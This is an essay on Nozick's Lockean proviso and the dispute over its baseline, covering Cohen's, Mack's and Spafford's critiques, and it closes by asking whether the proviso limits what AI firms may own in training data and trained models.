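# Nozick's Lockean proviso, its baseline, and what AI firms may own

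## What Nozick's proviso allows and forbids

Under Nozick's Lockean proviso, a person may turn an unowned thing into private property as long as this leaves nobody else worse off. Someone whose taking would leave others worse off may compensate them instead. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) set out the proviso in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defense of a minimal state that only protects people's lives, liberty, property and contracts. He accepts few other limits on how much one person may own, so how much his theory restricts ownership in practice depends a good deal on how often the proviso applies. The same question arises for AI companies and their hold on data, markets and machines.

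### Locke's condition

The idea comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In *Of Property* (1690), the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke assumes that God gave the earth to mankind in common and asks how one person can come to own a piece of it. He answers that people acquire things through labor. Each person owns his own body and its work, so whoever gathers acorns or plows a field joins something of his own to the thing and makes it his, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others." Locke argues that this cannot require everyone's consent, because people would have starved while waiting for it. A man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, since the whole river remains for the next man. Locke adds that no one may take more than he can use before it spoils. He also argues that farmers enlarge the common stock, because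 ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so a man who encloses ten in effect gives ninety to mankind.

Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant "enough, and as good" as a requirement. Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, reports that over several decades several writers have built a compelling textual case against the traditional view that anyone who appropriates resources must leave enough for everyone else. Nozick follows the traditional view. According to *John Locke*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, Nozick gave the clause its usual name, "the Lockean proviso," and Locke would scarcely have recognized much of what Nozick did with it.

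### Where appropriation fits in Nozick's theory

For Nozick, whether someone's holdings are just depends on how they got them. A principle of justice in acquisition covers how unowned things come to have owners. A principle of justice in transfer covers sales, gifts and other voluntary exchanges. A principle of rectification covers what people owe one another after theft, fraud or enslavement, and it would draw on the best available estimate of what would have happened without the wrong. Nozick argues that just transfers preserve the justice of a distribution of property in the same way that valid inferences preserve truth.

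Much depends on how things are first acquired, since a chain of honest sales cannot give the last buyer a good title if the first owner had none. Yet Nozick never specifies which acts turn an unowned thing into property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* treats this gap as a serious problem for him. He doubts Locke's answer, that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labor with them, and raises two puzzles that he leaves open. If he pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, does he come to own the sea, or has he just wasted his juice? If an astronaut clears a plot on Mars, has he mixed his labor with the plot or with the planet? The proviso is therefore the most definite part of Nozick's account of acquisition. Whatever the right process of appropriation turns out to be, it does not confer ownership when the proviso is breached.

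### The regress from Z to A

A filter like this is necessary because every appropriation takes away other people's liberty to use the thing. That loss need not make them worse off. Nozick imagines taking a grain of sand from the beach at Coney Island. Others can no longer do as they like with that grain, but they have plenty of other grains, and the new owner might use his in a way that benefits them by more than they lost.

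Nozick sets out an argument that if Locke's proviso fails now, it never held, at least for permanent, inheritable property. This contradicts the common view that the proviso held when land was plentiful and no longer does. Let Z be the first person who finds that there is not enough and as good left to appropriate. Y, the last person to appropriate, left Z in that position and so breached the proviso. X, who appropriated just before Y, therefore left Y with no permissible appropriation, so X breached it too. The same reasoning applies to W, who appropriated before X, and so on back to A, the first person to claim a permanent property right. On this reasoning, nobody has ever validly acquired such a right.

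Nozick thinks the argument overlooks a distinction between two ways another person's appropriation can leave someone worse off. He may lose the chance to improve his situation by appropriating something himself, or he may lose the free use of something he used before without owning it. A stringent proviso would forbid both losses, unless something else made up for the lost opportunity. A weaker proviso would forbid only the loss of free use, and under it the regress stops at the first step. Z can no longer appropriate anything, but there may still be things for Z to use as before. If so, Y has done nothing wrong, and there is no wrong to trace back to X.

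Nozick adopts the weaker proviso but gives little direct argument for it. He says it is "arguable" that nobody can legitimately complain when the weaker condition holds, admits that this is less clear than under the stringent one, and allows that Locke may have meant the stringent one. He also notes that people who share a shrinking commons may suffer from crowding long before it is gone. *No empeorar la situación de otros* (Schwember and Loewe 2021) defends him against the charge that any proviso ends up canceling every title to property. It argues that the critics who make this charge overlook the difference between using a thing and appropriating it.

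The distinction stops the regress, but it does not by itself permit a world in which everything useful has an owner. Suppose Y takes the last field that anyone may freely graze. Z has now lost free use as well, so Y's appropriation fails even the weaker condition, although X's still passes. To permit a fully owned world, Nozick must also claim that private property gives people like Z enough to make up for what they lost. He draws on familiar arguments that private property puts resources in the hands of those who can use them most productively and lets people try out new ideas without persuading a committee. On these arguments, it also lets people choose which risks to bear, encourages some owners to save resources for future markets, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. He insists that he is not making a utilitarian case for property, but showing that those who can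 no longer appropriate are not worse off. He raises the question of what baseline their situation should be compared with, but does not settle it.

### The test and its two exclusions

Nozick's proviso, as he states it on page 178, can be set out as four questions:

1. Was the thing unowned before this person took it?
2. Who was at liberty to use it then and is not now?
3. Are any of those people worse off on balance, as a result, than they would be at the baseline, the situation with which one compares their present position?
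4. If so, has the appropriator compensated them, so that their position is no longer worse?

An appropriation violates the proviso only if the answer to the third question is yes and the answer to the fourth is no. Nozick calls such an appropriation "illegitimate." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the penalty more mildly, saying that people who otherwise acquired their property justly may keep it but must pay those whom the system of holdings has left worse off on net.

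"On balance" means that another gain can cancel a person's loss of use, but only if that same person receives the gain. Against readers who see disguised utilitarianism in the passage, Milburn (2016) stresses in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* that the test applies to each person separately, so a large benefit to society does not excuse leaving one person below the baseline. In principle, this makes the proviso stricter than a rule that only counts totals.

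Nozick then excludes two kinds of harm: the loss of chances to appropriate, which follows from his choice of the weaker condition, and losses from competition. If I appropriate materials, make what you sell, and take some of your customers, I have worsened your position in an everyday sense without breaching the proviso. Milburn repeats an example from the philosopher Joachim Wündisch. Two firms log timber. A third person, tired of high prices, claims a forest and starts selling wood, and the price falls. The two firms earn less, but it would be odd to say that the newcomer owes them compensation. They lose income because buyers have another seller, whereas the proviso covers only losses from no longer being free to use what was appropriated, in this case to walk into the forest and cut trees.

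### The historical shadow

Nozick applies the proviso to transfers as well as to first appropriation. Otherwise, a person forbidden to appropriate all the drinkable water in the world could appropriate some of it and buy the rest from willing sellers with good title. Every title, he writes, carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. An owner may not transfer his holding into a combination that breaches the proviso, or use it, alone or together with others, in a way that puts people below their baseline. More weakly, "and messily," the proviso may also forbid him to charge certain prices.

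Nozick describes two ways in which one person could end up owning the whole supply of a substance. A buyer might make secret simultaneous bids to all the owners, each of whom sells believing he can easily buy more from the others. Or a natural catastrophe might destroy every supply but one. The original appropriation and the later transfers and events together violate the proviso, but this does not show that the original appropriation was wrong by itself. Schwember and Loewe quote another case from an earlier chapter of Nozick's book, in which one person traps another by buying all the land around him. Nozick rejects the reply that the trapped man might leave by helicopter, because he thinks the adequacy of a theory of property should not depend on the available technology. He leaves the problem to the proviso on transfers.

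The shadow also affects what sort of claim the needy person has. Nozick holds that the owner's title never included the power to exclude people in such an emergency, so the emergency does not override a property right. An overridden right leaves a trace, he says, and there is none here. Natural Rights Libertarian, a site that carries an extract from the book *Nozick's Libertarian Project*, gives a different basis for the same result. On its account, the first owners took land and water subject to a duty to respect other people's equal right to preserve themselves. They met that duty as long as other land and water lay unclaimed, and later owners inherit the duty along with the property. Emergency cases would then need no hypothetical comparison of welfare, so Nozick would not have to fix a baseline for them.

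### Nozick's cases

Nozick takes from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall the case of a traveler who reaches the only water in a desert a few miles ahead of others and appropriates all of it. The others would have drunk freely had he left it alone, so losing its use makes them worse off, and he may not charge what he likes. Nozick gives the same verdict on a man who owned one water hole among many until the rest dried up. The man has done nothing wrong, but the proviso still limits his property right. A footnote adds that the verdict would be different if his hole had survived because of special precautions he took. Nozick does not explain why, but the likely reason is that without those precautions no one would have had water, so his holding it would deprive the others of nothing.

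The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it as a trespasser. If the island had stayed unowned, the sailor could have come ashore, whereas an owner with the right to exclude him could send him back into the sea. Schwember and Loewe point out that the sailor gains the use of the island but no share in its ownership. This distinction between use and ownership is harder to maintain for food or water, because using them consumes them, and the owner may have to bear the loss.

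**The medical researcher.** Nozick finds no breach of the proviso when a researcher synthesizes a drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher took only chemicals from the common stock, and others can still get those. Nozick reaches this verdict even though the researcher controls the entire supply, like the owner of the water hole, and people who cannot meet his terms may die, like the thirsty traveler. Nozick compares the researcher to the only surgeon able to perform a certain operation, who does not wrong patients by eating ordinary food to keep up his strength. A second person who bought the researcher's whole stock would not breach the proviso either. For Nozick, the case shows that the proviso is not an "end-state principle," a rule that judges a situation by who ends up with what. The verdict depends on the ingredients being plentiful.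 If the researcher had used up the world's supply of a rare mineral that others were using, they would have lost something, and the four questions would apply to the mineral.

**The substance in a remote place.** Someone finds a natural substance in a remote place that treats a disease, and appropriates all of it. Like the first man at the water hole, he has taken something that already existed. But nobody else would have found it, so for now nobody is worse off. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found the substance, and at some point his exclusive hold begins to deprive people of something they would otherwise have had. Nozick suggests that this might justify limiting the property right, for example by restricting the finder's power to bequeath it.

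An inventor's patent satisfies the proviso for the same reason as the drug, since the invention would not exist without him and the patent therefore does not deprive others of it. This reasoning does not apply to people who invent the same thing independently, so Nozick concludes that they should be free to use and sell their own invention, though they may have to prove that they did not copy. But once an invention is known, few people will try to reinvent it, and it becomes hard to say what would count as independent discovery. Nozick therefore proposes a time limit on patents, as a rough estimate of how long others would have taken to make the same invention without knowing about it.

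These cases all depend on what people would have had if the owner had not taken or made the thing. The water hole and the island also involve something people need to stay alive. Milburn thinks Nozick chose them with care, noting that Nozick says nothing about a person who acquires all the world's emeralds or its finest beaches. But the proviso as Nozick states it is not limited to necessities, and his point about independent inventors applies to inventions of every kind. If owning all the emeralds does not violate the proviso, it must be because going without emeralds does not put anyone below the baseline, and that depends on where the baseline is.

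### The prediction about markets

Nozick believes that a freely operating market will not in fact breach the proviso. His main reason is that the baseline is very low compared with what a society with private property produces, so the question of a breach arises only in a catastrophe or on a desert island. He adds that it is hard to buy the whole supply of a scarce substance, because the remainder gets more expensive as someone buys more. This applies to monopolies built up by open purchase, but not to those that result from secret bids or natural disasters, and Nozick himself says only that the proviso "(almost?) never" comes into effect. He also argues that the way one protection agency comes to dominate a territory in his account has no parallel in other trades, because that agency uses force against its rivals, while ordinary businesses only compete.

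From this he infers that the proviso will give the state no significant opportunity to do more than the minimum. He even says that, but for the effects of earlier illegitimate state action, people would find a breach of the proviso no more interesting than any other logical possibility. He calls this an empirical historical claim and says that anyone who disagrees is making one too. He gives no figures for it, and it depends most on the low baseline, which he says needs more investigation than he can give it in the book.

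## Worse off than what? The dispute over the baseline

Nozick admits on page 177 that the baseline is hard to determine, and Milburn notes in *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* that Nozick does not return to the question. Suppose a farmer fences a meadow where a neighbor used to graze her goats. The neighbor may be poorer than if the meadow had stayed open, but far richer than if nobody had ever owned anything. Whether the farmer has breached the proviso depends on which of these situations is the baseline.

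### Two readings of the text

The no-property baseline is how a person would fare if there were no private property. The single-appropriation baseline is how that person would fare if this particular thing had stayed unowned and open to use. The farmer probably satisfies the proviso under the no-property baseline but violates it under the single-appropriation baseline.

Milburn argues that Nozick meant the no-property baseline. On page 177, Nozick asks whether "a system allowing appropriation and permanent property" worsens the situation of people who can no longer appropriate, and he answers by listing the general benefits of private property. Those benefits would be irrelevant if only the effects of one appropriation mattered. Nozick also describes the baseline as very low, which fits a world without property much better than our world with one more piece of land left unowned. Milburn adds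 an observation from the philosopher David Schmidtz that virtually no one thinks a single appropriation has much chance of passing the stricter test when resources are scarce. If Nozick had meant that test, he could hardly have believed, as he did, that free markets would not breach the proviso.

Richard Arneson and Peter Vallentyne instead take Nozick to compare people's position with how they would fare if the resource had remained unowned. Vallentyne calls Nozick's reference to a "system" a slip. Elsewhere he allows that Nozick sometimes reasons about whole systems, but thinks this is out of place in a theory about the justice of particular holdings. Milburn replies that a slip would not explain the long list of benefits Nozick gives next.

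Their reading has better support in Nozick's formal statement on page 178, where he asks whether people no longer free to use "the thing" are "thereby" worse off. Spafford (2023), in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, notes that this wording concerns a particular thing, though he thinks the text as a whole supports the no-property baseline. Nozick's exemption of independent inventors from patents is stronger evidence for Arneson and Vallentyne. Someone who independently invents a better toaster, but is barred from selling it by another inventor's patent, is still much richer than she would be in a world without property. She has no complaint under the no-property baseline, so Nozick must be comparing her position with one in which that patent did not exist.

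Wündisch's logging example is meant to count against the single-appropriation baseline. Under that baseline, the newcomer would owe the established firms compensation, since they would be better off if she had left the forest alone. But Nozick separately excludes losses from competition, and that exclusion gives the right answer whichever baseline he uses. He would hardly need it with the no-property baseline, since few businesses that lose customers end up worse off than people in a world without property.

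Nozick's text does not settle the matter, because he uses both baselines. His prediction that markets will almost never breach the proviso depends on the no-property baseline, while his argument about patents depends on the single-appropriation baseline. Milburn is probably right that Nozick would have chosen the no-property baseline if pressed, but Nozick would then have needed another reason to let independent inventors use their inventions.

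The no-property baseline is also hard to apply. Milburn rejects the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's suggestion that it is simply the state of nature, because people without property would still have made progress, though extremely slowly. A world without property would also have had a different history, so nobody now alive would have been born in it. Milburn proposes comparing each person with someone sufficiently similar in that world. This rough comparison may be enough for people who gain a great deal from private property, but it helps much less with people who gain little, who are the most likely to have a claim.

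### Cohen's two-person world

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought Nozick's comparison was too narrow however one reads it. He gave his critique as a lecture in 1983 and published a shorter version as *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985). In this critique, Cohen does not dispute self-ownership, the idea that each person has the same rights over himself that a slaveholder claims over a slave. He argues that people who accept it need not accept very unequal ownership of land and other resources.

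The full version, *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, describes a world with two people, A and B, who both live off unowned land without getting in each other's way. A gets *m* bushels of wheat from it and B gets *n*. Then A appropriates all the land, or enough of it that B cannot live off the rest. A offers B a wage of *n* + *p* bushels to work there, where *p* is zero or more, and B has to accept. A organizes the work well, output rises, and A ends up with *m* + *q*, where *q* is larger than *p*. Cohen compares this outcome with several others. The last column uses illustrative numbers, with *m* and *n* at 10, *p* at 1, *q* at 5, *r* at 1 and *s* at 2.

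| What happens to the land | A gets | B gets | Example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A appropriates it | *m* + *q* | *n* + *p* | 15, 11 |
| It stays unowned | *m* | *n* | 10, 10 |
| B appropriates it and organizes as well as A | *m* + *p* | *n* + *q* | 11, 15 |
| B appropriates it and organizes better than A | *m* + *q* + *r* | *n* + *p* + *s* | 16, 13 |
| B appropriates it and organizes worse than A | *m* | *n* | 10, 10 |

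If we measure B's position in wheat, A's appropriation satisfies Nozick's proviso, because B gets at least *n*. This holds on either baseline, because land is the only thing to own in this world, and if A had not taken it there would have been no property at all.

If B could have organized the work as well as A and had taken the land first, B would have had 15 bushels and A 11. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of first come, first served. B may have held back out of consideration for A, in which case A profits from being more ruthless. If B is the better organizer, both would have had more wheat with B as owner, yet the proviso still allows A to keep B off the land. Cohen also imagines that only B can organize, and that A takes the land and then hires B to plan the work for the same *n* + *p*. A's appropriation still satisfies the proviso, although B produced the whole gain.

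Nozick can reply, though not strongly, that these comparisons do not show that A breached the proviso. B has lost the chance to appropriate the land, and Nozick's weaker proviso deliberately ignores that kind of loss. Cohen does not claim that A breached it. But the comparisons do show how much Nozick gives up by ignoring such losses, a choice he hardly defends, and B has a fairly good complaint. I think Cohen succeeds, against both baselines, in showing that passing the test does not give B sufficient reason to respect A's title.

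Schmidtz replies differently to complaints about people who got there first. He argues that original appropriation benefits latecomers far more than the appropriators. In a passage Milburn quotes, Schmidtz compares Americans today with the settlers at Jamestown, who could not have imagined what their successors take for granted, including several more decades of life. This is a good reply to someone who thinks latecomers would be better off if everything had stayed unowned, but it does not answer Cohen's B, who compares A's ownership with other ways of owning the same land. It also describes latecomers in general, whereas Nozick's proviso requires that each person be no worse off.

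Cohen makes the same point about whole economies. The economist Hal Varian had argued that, under certain conditions, some market-socialist arrangements would be more productive than the capitalism Nozick favors. Varian's argument is irrelevant if capitalism is to be compared only with leaving land unowned, but Cohen sees no reason to exclude organized alternatives. One might also ask how B would have fared if A and B had farmed the land together or divided it equally.

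Cohen accepts that this wider comparison would rule out capitalism and almost certainly every other economic system too, because under almost any system somebody would have done better under another one that it would be arbitrary to ignore. He concludes that one must give up testing economic systems in this way. One replacement he considers is John Rawls's difference principle, which compares the worst-off group under each system, whoever is in it. If the poorest person has 6 units under one system, and a different person would be poorest with 5 under another, the principle selects the first system, even if the person with 6 would have had 9 under the second. A Lockean test would uphold that person's complaint. Cohen's argument therefore damages the proviso as a defense of capitalism more than it supports any particular rival system.

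### Joint ownership

If B is a poor organizer, B would have gained nothing by taking the land first. Cohen thinks A's appropriation may still be unjustified, because its justification depends on the land having been unowned to begin with. Suppose A and B owned it jointly instead. Neither could then fence it off without the other's agreement, whatever the compensation, just as a joint owner of a house may not wall off a third of it against the other owner's will. In the numerical example, A's plan produces six extra bushels and gives B one of them. With a veto, B could turn down that offer and probably bargain for more. Cohen complains that Nozick needs the premise that the world was originally unowned but neither defends nor even states it.

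The usual objection is that joint ownership makes self-ownership worthless. Everything people do takes up space and uses things, so if everyone owns the world together, nobody may do anything without permission. Cohen (1986) concedes this, concluding provisionally that genuine joint ownership of the world settles the outcome by itself and reduces people's other rights to a formality. But he replies that a worker without property has much the same problem under capitalism, since he cannot use land or machines without an owner's permission.

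*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, answers that the similarity disappears in a larger population, because each additional owner under capitalism is another person who might offer the worker a job, while each additional joint owner is another person who might refuse permission. This is a convincing reason not to organize a society by universal veto, but it doesn't support the premise that land was free for the first taker. Land could instead be divided, so that A and B each had half and could use their share without asking anyone. The objection also doesn't affect the cases in which B could have been the owner, since none of them assumes joint ownership.

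### B's lost independence

So far the comparison has counted only wheat, but B also used to work independently and now takes orders from A. Cohen finds it extraordinary that libertarians, who care so much about people running their own lives, tend to leave this out. If B's loss of independence counts, we can't tell whether A has satisfied the proviso without putting a value on that loss. Cohen sets the point aside to show that his other arguments work without it. The objection concerns what "worse off" means, so it applies whatever the baseline is.

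Cohen also thinks Nozick is inconsistent. Nozick would not let the state tax someone against his will to pay for a health plan that benefits him, yet he lets A take the land against B's will as long as B is no worse off. Nozick could say that the tax violates B's property rights and the appropriation does not. Cohen replies that this assumes the account of property in dispute.

The libertarian philosopher Bas van der Vossen has proposed a proviso that measures dependence instead of welfare: appropriation must not leave people more dependent on other people's choices than they would be without it. He thinks a competitive labor market can satisfy this even when everything is owned, because a worker whom one employer turns away can go to another. Spafford doubts this. Suppose X and Y own everything and the latecomer Z needs a job. If only Y will hire Z, Z depends on Y. If both will, Z depends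 on neither, but Y's appropriation was permissible only because X was also willing to hire Z, so Y depended on X. Adding more owners moves the dependence to an earlier owner without removing it. Spafford concludes that some resources must remain for latecomers to appropriate. His argument works only if depending on others for one's power to appropriate is as objectionable as depending on them for a living, and van der Vossen might reasonably deny that.

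### Doing without a proviso

Some libertarians respond to these problems by dropping the proviso. Jan Narveson argues that ownership consists entirely of rights to act without interference, and that one can interfere only with something a person is already doing. On his view, the first person to reach an unused thing interferes with nobody by taking it, so nothing restricts his doing so. Cohen objected that this relies on the absurd principle that people have no right to do anything they have not already begun to do. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* defends a narrower principle, that nobody can be the original owner of a thing without having done something with it. The article compares latecomers to someone who arrives at a laundromat and finds the machine taken. He may be frustrated, but he has no claim against the person using it.

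The narrower principle may well be true, but it does not establish Narveson's conclusion. Appropriation gives everyone else a duty to keep off something they were previously free to use. The fact that nobody owned it before does not explain why one person may impose this duty without meeting any condition. The laundromat customer can wait for the machine, whereas an appropriator may exclude people permanently. The article concedes that the only pond in a desert is a weak point for libertarian theory, but suggests that such cases are unlikely and that morality can deal with them without changing property rights. Dropping the proviso would end the dispute over the baseline, but it would also mean giving up Nozick's verdict on the water hole.

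### Mack's self-ownership proviso

Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher at Tulane University, tries to keep that verdict without comparing people's welfare to a baseline. In *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), he derives a proviso from a richer idea of self-ownership. *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers 2021) explains the reasoning. People own their talents and energies as well as their bodies, and these powers are useless without a world to apply them to. One can therefore wrong people without touching them. In an example based on one of Mack's, Adam owns a magic wand and uses it to move objects out of Zelda's reach whenever she is about to use them. He has not injured her or taken anything she owns, but he has made her powers worthless. Mack's proviso forbids people to use their property in ways that severely disable others like this. It limits how owners may use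 their property but does not cancel their title, so the man with the only water hole still owns it, though he may not charge whatever he likes.

Mack presumes that a market economy satisfies his proviso, because it generally gives people more ways to use their abilities. A person can rebut this presumption by showing that the range of work open to her is strikingly narrower than supporters of markets would predict for someone with her talents. Mack expects such cases mainly where there is a natural monopoly or an effective cartel. In Cohen's example, A is the only employer and so looks like such a monopolist. B's dependence on A therefore has some weight under Mack's proviso, but none under Nozick's.

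The two provisos also differ over people whose labor nobody wants to buy. Cohen says that Nozick would say such a person has no grievance even if he dies, because he would have died in the state of nature anyway. Mack would ask whether the market is working as its supporters expect. If it is, and there is no demand for this person's talents, it is unclear what Mack's proviso would give him.

Mack avoids a natural baseline because he thinks nobody could calculate one. He asks how many microchips are worth a hectare of rice paddy, and whether one should imagine nature before or after the last Ice Age. Rodgers, who is otherwise sympathetic, argues that Mack cannot avoid such a baseline altogether, because one cannot tell whether owners have disabled someone's powers without some idea of what those powers could have achieved in a world without private property. I think Rodgers is right, at least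 where a market offers a person little and one needs to know whether owners are to blame. In such cases, Mack's proviso needs a rough no-property baseline. Peter Bornschein argues in *The self-ownership proviso: A critique* (2018) that self-ownership cannot justify Mack's proviso.

### A world without the appropriator

Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, keeps the proviso but changes the baseline to one under which almost nobody can own natural resources. He begins with Daniel Attas's objection to the no-property baseline. The proviso is supposed to justify particular appropriations, and the benefits of property in general cannot do that. Suppose a farmer takes a field to grow peanuts, and the neighbor who used to enjoy the field is allergic to them. The neighbor gains a great deal from other people's farms, so the appropriation satisfies the proviso under the no-property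 baseline, even though this farmer contributed none of those gains.

Spafford compares the farmer to a nurse who leaves a small metal sphere in a patient's chest during a life-saving operation. The patient is better off than she would have been without the operation, but that does not justify leaving the sphere there. One should ask how she would have fared if the operation had gone ahead without that nurse. Likewise, Spafford argues, one should ask how people would have fared if the appropriator had never existed.

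The sphere example is a strong argument against the no-property baseline. A defender could say that individual holdings are necessary parts of a beneficial system, as an incision is a necessary part of surgery. In his other paper, Spafford replies that this justifies only the parts that contribute to the benefit, so one must still examine each appropriation separately. The argument does not affect the single-appropriation baseline, which already requires this.

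Spafford's new baseline alone rules out many appropriations. A person may not appropriate a fishpond, even to prevent overfishing, if one neighbor wants fish only this month and would be worse off as a result. But many appropriations that benefit everyone would still be allowed. To exclude nearly all of them, Spafford adds a second condition: others must not end up worse off even if the owner later waives some of his rights and keeps the rest. He imagines an explorer who claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every day. Unknown to the hiker, her sunscreen would permanently spoil the only drinking water, so she benefits from being kept out altogether. But the explorer could let her swim once and then keep her out, leaving her with spoiled water and no more swimming. Because that is possible, the explorer cannot own the waterfall. Almost any owner could choose to enforce only the rights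 that hurt others most, so on this view practically nobody owns any natural resource.

People can still own their bodies, though with somewhat weaker rights than libertarians usually claim. If I refuse to give you a kidney, you are no worse off than if I had never existed.

The conclusion about natural resources depends heavily on the second condition, which I find much less convincing than the sphere example. It denies the explorer ownership because of something she may never do. Nozick's historical shadow, which limits later uses of property, deals with the same danger. Spafford considers limiting owners' power to waive their rights, but objects that anyone defending this limit would have to explain why an owner's consent is not enough. The shadow offers an explanation, since an owner who acquired the waterfall subject to the proviso never had the right to use it to make the hiker worse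 off.

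## Does the proviso reach what AI firms acquire?

Under any baseline, Nozick's proviso protects only people who have lost the free use of something. Much of what AI firms acquire either was never free for others to use or still is. Almost no published work applies Nozick's own version of the proviso to AI, so one has to extend his discussion of water holes and drugs to cases he never considered.

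### Training data

To train a language model, a developer copies an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. If a firm trains on a novel whose copyright has expired, everyone else can still read it, reprint it or train on it, so the proviso permits the copying. The firm is like Locke's man who takes a long drink from a river and leaves the whole river for others. A firm that bought the only copy of an archive and locked it up would be in a different position, because no one else could use it.

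Huang and Siddarth (2023) describe a less direct loss in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. They use "digital commons" to mean wikis, forums, open-source software and the infrastructure behind them. People who get answers from a model may stop visiting the sites that supplied the answers, and then stop contributing to them. Others may keep new work private for fear that it will help replace them. Models can also produce text of doubtful quality much faster than people can write or check it. Someone who relied on a free programming forum is worse off if it empties or fills up with errors.

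This probably does not breach the proviso. The firm has not closed the forum, and drawing its visitors away looks like competition. Filling the forum with bad text is more like fouling a river that others drink from. Nozick's "historical shadow" of the proviso, which limits how owners use their property, might cover that. But the harm has to be real and large. Huang and Siddarth wrote in 2023 that researchers had studied very few of these risks, and none extensively.

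The complaint about copyrighted work is different, because a copyrighted book already has an owner and the firm did not appropriate an unowned thing. If training on the book infringes the author's rights, the wrong is taking without consent. Nozick's principle of rectification covers that wrong, and the author need not show that she is below any baseline. Her claim depends instead on which rights she has over the book.

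American courts have not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. One of them added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its rival Westlaw, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Bracha, a copyright scholar, thinks both sides in the fair-use debate start from a mistake, because a copy used only for training doesn't deliver the author's expression to anyone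 and so uses nothing that copyright protects. The European Union and Singapore have legal exceptions for computational analysis of existing works, as Chesterman (2025) notes in *Good models borrow, great models steal*.

A follower of Nozick might even direct the complaint at copyright instead. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, argues that the right baseline for copyright is a world in which anyone may reuse any published work, as people could for most of history. Copyright takes that liberty away, so the author's exclusive right needs justifying. Lambrecht concludes that copyright breaches Locke's original condition. It might still meet Nozick's weaker one, if the extra books it encourages make up for the lost liberty. Either way, a firm that trains on a published book exercises a liberty that everyone would have in Lambrecht's baseline.

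### Arguments from fraud and exclusion

The most developed philosophical case against AI firms' ownership is that they acquire data by fraud. Li (2019), in *Data Ownership, Fraud and the Tainted AI*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, starts from the principle that nobody legitimately owns what they make from unjustly acquired materials. In Li's view, people own the data they create by thought alone, such as an expert's moves in the board game Go. They may not own facts like their height, but they own the labor of reporting them. Li argues that firms obtain both the data and the labor by deception, for instance when users believe they are solving a security puzzle but are training a text-recognition system.

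Li compares this to scientists who want a valuable material from a mountaintop. If enough people walk on a patch of ground, they will set off a landslide that opens a path to the material. The scientists build a circus next to the patch and tell the villagers nothing. The villagers enjoy the show, but by walking on the patch they have worked for the scientists without knowing it.

This argument doesn't use the proviso. Li mentions in a footnote that someone might wrong others by taking too much of an unowned world, but sets the idea aside. Li defines fraud as a misleading offer that the victim accepts, so the argument usually doesn't cover data scraped from public websites, where the firm has made the writers no offer. Li also concedes that people would have no complaint based on property if firms used their own sensors to gather facts about people's bodies.

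Li answers the objection that copying data leaves its creator no worse off. Li argues that each contribution helps build systems that may disrupt the contributor's life, as when someone trains for years to drive trucks and self-driving trucks then replace human drivers. The would-be driver's loss is real, but it comes from competition, and she can still use her data as before. The same is true of the news publishers in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, who may lose advertising revenue when readers rely on an AI system's paraphrase instead of clicking through. That article proposes a new legal right over training, which may be a good idea, but Nozick's proviso does not establish such a right.

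James McIntyre (2026), in *The Right to Restrict AI Training*, offers two other arguments from property, which Bozenhard (2026) sets out in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*. The first would give creators a right like a patent, so that others would need permission to learn from their work. Freedom of thought would usually outweigh this right when a person learns, but a model has no such freedom. McIntyre doubts that creators have a right this strong and prefers the second argument, which compares websites with art galleries. A gallery may admit visitors and ban cameras, so a website may admit readers and ban the programs that collect training data.

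Bozenhard replies that artists seldom own the gallery that shows their work. Meta, for example, has trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users had no practical way to refuse. He would justify restrictions by pointing out that people, unlike models, can answer for how they draw on others' work. Neither author relies on the proviso, but Bozenhard's objection resembles Cohen's complaint about B, since creators, like B, depend on terms that an owner sets.

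### The trained model as the researcher's drug

A trained model is a lot like the drug that Nozick's researcher makes from ordinary chemicals. The text used to train it is still available, and nobody could use the model before the firm built it. On Nozick's reasoning, the firm may therefore sell access only on its own terms, even to people who badly need it. The likeness fails if the firm stole some of the materials, but the objection would then be to the theft and would not depend on the proviso.

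Lambrecht finds a gap in Nozick's reasoning about inventions, which is that a work that depends on its maker might well have existed without the maker's exclusive right. Lambrecht imagines three creators. The first would create only in return for an exclusive right, so that right deprives nobody. The second, an altruist, creates anyway and never claims the right. The third, an opportunist, would also have created anyway but claims the right because it is available, and so keeps others from using something they would otherwise have had.

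Some AI developers do not need exclusivity. In October 2026, the French company Mistral let anyone download the weights of its Large 4 model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). This does not show that the most expensive models would exist on the same terms. Lambrecht's objection applies to legal rights that stop people from copying what is already public. It does not apply to a firm that keeps its weights secret, because the liberty in his baseline covers only published works.

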